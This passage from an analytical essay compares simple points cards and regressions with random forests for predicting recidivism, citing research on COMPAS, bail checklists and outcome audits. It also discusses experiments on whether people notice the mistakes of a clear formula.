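For common outcomes, the card ranks about one fewer pair in 100 correctly than the best model does. For murder and manslaughter, it ranks eight fewer correctly, which is a serious loss, though using the regression instead avoids most of it. The murder and manslaughter results are also the least certain, because only about 80 people in the test records were arrested for such an offence. The forest probably did poorly on rare crimes because some methods are hard to tune for them, so an agency shouldn't conclude that forests always predict rare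 crimes badly.

The comparison favours simple formulas in that the records had no employment history and very little about education, so the complex models had few facts to combine. Two of the three researchers had also developed the points method. The card's AUC comes from 19 different cards for each outcome, each built to strike a different balance between missed reoffenders and false positives. An agency would normally issue one card, which would work best at the cut-off its developers built it for.

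Researchers already disagreed about this in 2013. Tollenaar and van der Heijden, whom Zeng and colleagues quote, concluded that newer methods had "no real advantage" over logistic regression and a similar technique on well-prepared data. Berk and Bleich claimed substantial gains for machine learning. Data preparation may explain part of the disagreement. If risk falls steeply until the age of 25 and slowly afterwards, a regression with a single weight for age will not capture the change, but a random forest will, and so will a regression with separate age bands like those in the bail checklist.

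*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) reported that a linear formula with two inputs was "nearly equivalent" to COMPAS with its 137 inputs. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* gives the two inputs as age and number of previous convictions. The near-equivalence supports Rudin's argument that the secrecy of COMPAS adds little accuracy. It is weaker evidence that complexity adds little, because Northpointe describes COMPAS as a regression with few inputs.

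*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) responds mainly to Dressel and Farid's other claim, that untrained people predict as well as COMPAS. On the Broward County data, Lin, Jung and colleagues got nearly the same result as Dressel and Farid. People were right 64 percent of the time, COMPAS 65 percent and Lin and Jung's own regression 68 percent. On three other datasets, the algorithms did better than people. According to Scientific American, researchers from an earlier study contested these findings.

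The reply also shows that two inputs are sometimes too few. Lin and colleagues gave participants and a regression ten further facts about 1,954 people on probation, such as their work and drug use. The half that the regression ranked as riskiest included 80 percent of those who later went back to jail or prison, compared with 58 percent for the participants' riskiest half. The extra facts improved the regression's rankings, but participants made little use of them. An agency that finds a two-input formula too crude can therefore try a longer formula before a random forest.

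#### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A two-input regression still performs respectably in recent work. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) used age and the number of earlier adult offences to predict rearrest in 1,000 Broward County cases, with an AUC of 0.72. For comparison, *Man and machine* (2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Those tools predicted different outcomes in different places, so these figures do not show that the two-input formula is better.

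*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) found a larger gap. Boosted trees predicted correctly in 73.7 percent of cases, a random forest in 72.2 percent and logistic regression in 65.6 percent. But linear discriminant analysis, which also adds up weighted inputs, reached 71.5 percent. The two linear methods usually give similar results, so the logistic regression may have been poorly built. An agency that compared boosted trees only with that regression would put the gain at about eight percentage points, but the gain over linear discriminant analysis is only about two.

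The biggest recent gains came with new information. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used language models to turn text messages sent and received in men's and women's facilities into inputs for predicting reoffending. In the women's unit, the AUC was 23 percent higher than with pre-entry facts alone. For men, models adapted to the task reached 0.70 to 0.72, an improvement of up to 35 percent. But if 0.72 is 35 percent better, the pre-entry facts alone gave an AUC of about 0.53, hardly better than chance. The study shows that messages can contain useful information when the other records are weak, but not that a language model would add as much to a good points card. Anyone challenging such a score would also have to dispute a language model's interpretation of months of conversation.

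### The case for a complex model

A random forest can pick up patterns its developers didn't specify, such as a conviction for violence predicting reoffending only among young men. A points card that counts the conviction equally for everyone will overestimate older men's risk and underestimate younger men's, unless its developers know to add a separate line for young men with that conviction.

A simple scorecard can be noticeably less accurate than a complex model. On Jung and colleagues' 22 public datasets, which covered subjects such as credit, heart disease and wine, random forests had an average AUC of 0.92, and scorecards with up to five inputs had 0.87. This means that, given one case with the outcome and one without, the scorecards ranked the two in the wrong order about 13 times in 100, and the forests about 8. None of the datasets concerned crime, where even the best models make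 far more mistakes, but an agency still can't assume that a scorecard will match a complex model on its own records.

More accurate scores also help people who would never challenge one. Suppose a scorecard and a random forest each mark 2,000 of 10,000 defendants as high risk. The scorecard marks 1,000 of them correctly and the forest 1,060, so the forest wrongly marks 60 fewer people. Suppose also that clerical errors wrongly put another 100 people in the high-risk category under either tool. If half of them can prove the error with the scorecard and none can with the forest, the scorecard allows 50 people to correct their scores, and the forest is still slightly better. Its advantage would grow if the agency reran the forest for anyone who disputed an entry. If the forest wrongly marked only 10 fewer people, the scorecard would be better. An agency can estimate the difference in wrong marks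 from its records, but it will know how many people correct their scores only if it counts successful challenges.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' study of bail in New York is often used to argue for machine learning in the courts. As Jung and colleagues point out, it proposed random forests to assist judges but did not consider simple rules. Comparing a model with judges can show that judges would benefit from a prediction, but not that the prediction has to be complex, especially since the two-input bail checklist also appeared to do better than nearly every judge.

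Whether a simple formula is good enough also depends on what the score is for. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a programme that could contact 100 people a month who were at risk of returning to jail. Random forests consistently did better than the other types of model at identifying these people. Among the 5 percent of people with the highest scores, 46 percent were booked into jail again within a year, compared with 2 percent of those with the lowest. A person the forest picks wrongly gets an unnecessary offer of help, which few people would challenge in court. An agency that used the same forest to refuse parole would have a much stronger duty to show each person why.

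### Checking a model without reading it

A supporter of complex models can argue that people can check a model's results without following its calculations. The agency could let outsiders audit outcomes, run a fixed set of test cases and give everyone the right to have their score rerun.

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot give an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome audit | Whether predictions match later behaviour, and which groups suffer more mistakes | Proof that their own score is wrong |
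| Fixed test cases | Whether the installed software still matches the approved version | Assurance that the approved version handles a case like theirs sensibly |
| Rerun with a corrected entry | Whether a false entry changed their score | A justification for how the model treats the true entries |

ProPublica's study of COMPAS was an outcome audit. A similar audit might have exposed the swapped equations in OxRec, because people who had never been in prison would have reoffended less often than the software predicted. But auditors would have had to wait up to two years for the outcomes, and they would have struggled to find the wrong drug weight. That error lowered the fictional Pieter's score by 1.7 points. With reoffending near 50 percent, an auditor would need at least 3,500 similar people to distinguish a gap of that size from chance, and even then couldn't tell whether a software error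 or a real change in behaviour had caused it. Someone comparing the code with the published weight could find the error in minutes.

Fixed test cases are a faster check. Staff run the same invented people through the software after every update and look for unexpected changes. They can work out the right answers for a points card by hand, but the expected answers for a random forest have to come from an approved copy of the same model, so the test will miss any fault in that copy. The cases also cover less of a large model. HART had 4.2 million decision points, and one person's forecast used roughly 6,600 of them, so 100 test cases would reach at most 16 percent.

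The rerun is the most useful of these checks for an individual, but it depends on the software being correct. Rerunning OxRec for a Dutch suspect who had never been in prison would have produced the same inflated score. A rerun also shows only the effect of the entries a person thinks to change, while a points card shows the effect of every entry at once.

Agencies need outcome audits and test cases even for simple formulas, because publishing PATTERN's points did not reveal the mistakes in the data behind them. But with a complex model, outsiders depend on the agency for almost everything, including the outcomes, the approved copy of the model and the rerun of a score. A law that allows such a model in decisions about liberty should give people enforceable rights to all three, with deadlines.

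### Whether people notice a clear formula's mistakes

The argument for simple formulas assumes that people who can see how a score works will notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested a version of this assumption in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018).

In one experiment, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a regression formula. Some saw a formula with two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area), and others saw one with eight. Half the participants could see the formula's weights, and the rest saw only the predicted price. The researchers chose apartments for which both formulas gave the same rounded price in nearly every case, so differences in participants' estimates came from how the formula was presented.

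In the first experiment, participants guessed what the formula would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow it more closely when it was right.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. Participants all tended to raise their own estimates in response, but those who could see the formula's weights corrected its price less than those who could not. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

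In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the formula, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, some participants received a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The weights again made people worse at correcting the formula when there was no message, but made essentially no difference when there was one. The researchers think the weights distracted people from the apartment's unusual features.

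These findings apply most directly to an official who glances at a score sheet while making a routine decision. They suggest that printing all the points on a judge's form may not help the judge spot an unusual defendant. It might work better to warn officials about unusual cases, or to ask them to record their own estimate before they see the score.

The experiments are less informative about a defence lawyer or an inspector. The participants earned between $1 and $2.50, had nothing at stake and saw each apartment briefly. A lawyer can spend an hour on one client, knows the client's circumstances and is looking for a mistake. She may also be looking for a different kind of mistake, such as a false entry or a wrong sum, which she can find by recalculating the score without judging whether the formula is sensible. A readable formula also helped the researchers, who designed the apartment with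 three bathrooms after seeing how much the formula added for each bathroom. They note that such a weakness would have been harder to find in an opaque model.

People with the time and motive to check a score may still not do it, as the Dutch lawyers whose clients' risk was overestimated showed. An agency that chooses a simple formula because people can check it should pay someone outside the team that runs it to recalculate a random sample of scores every year and publish the number of errors.
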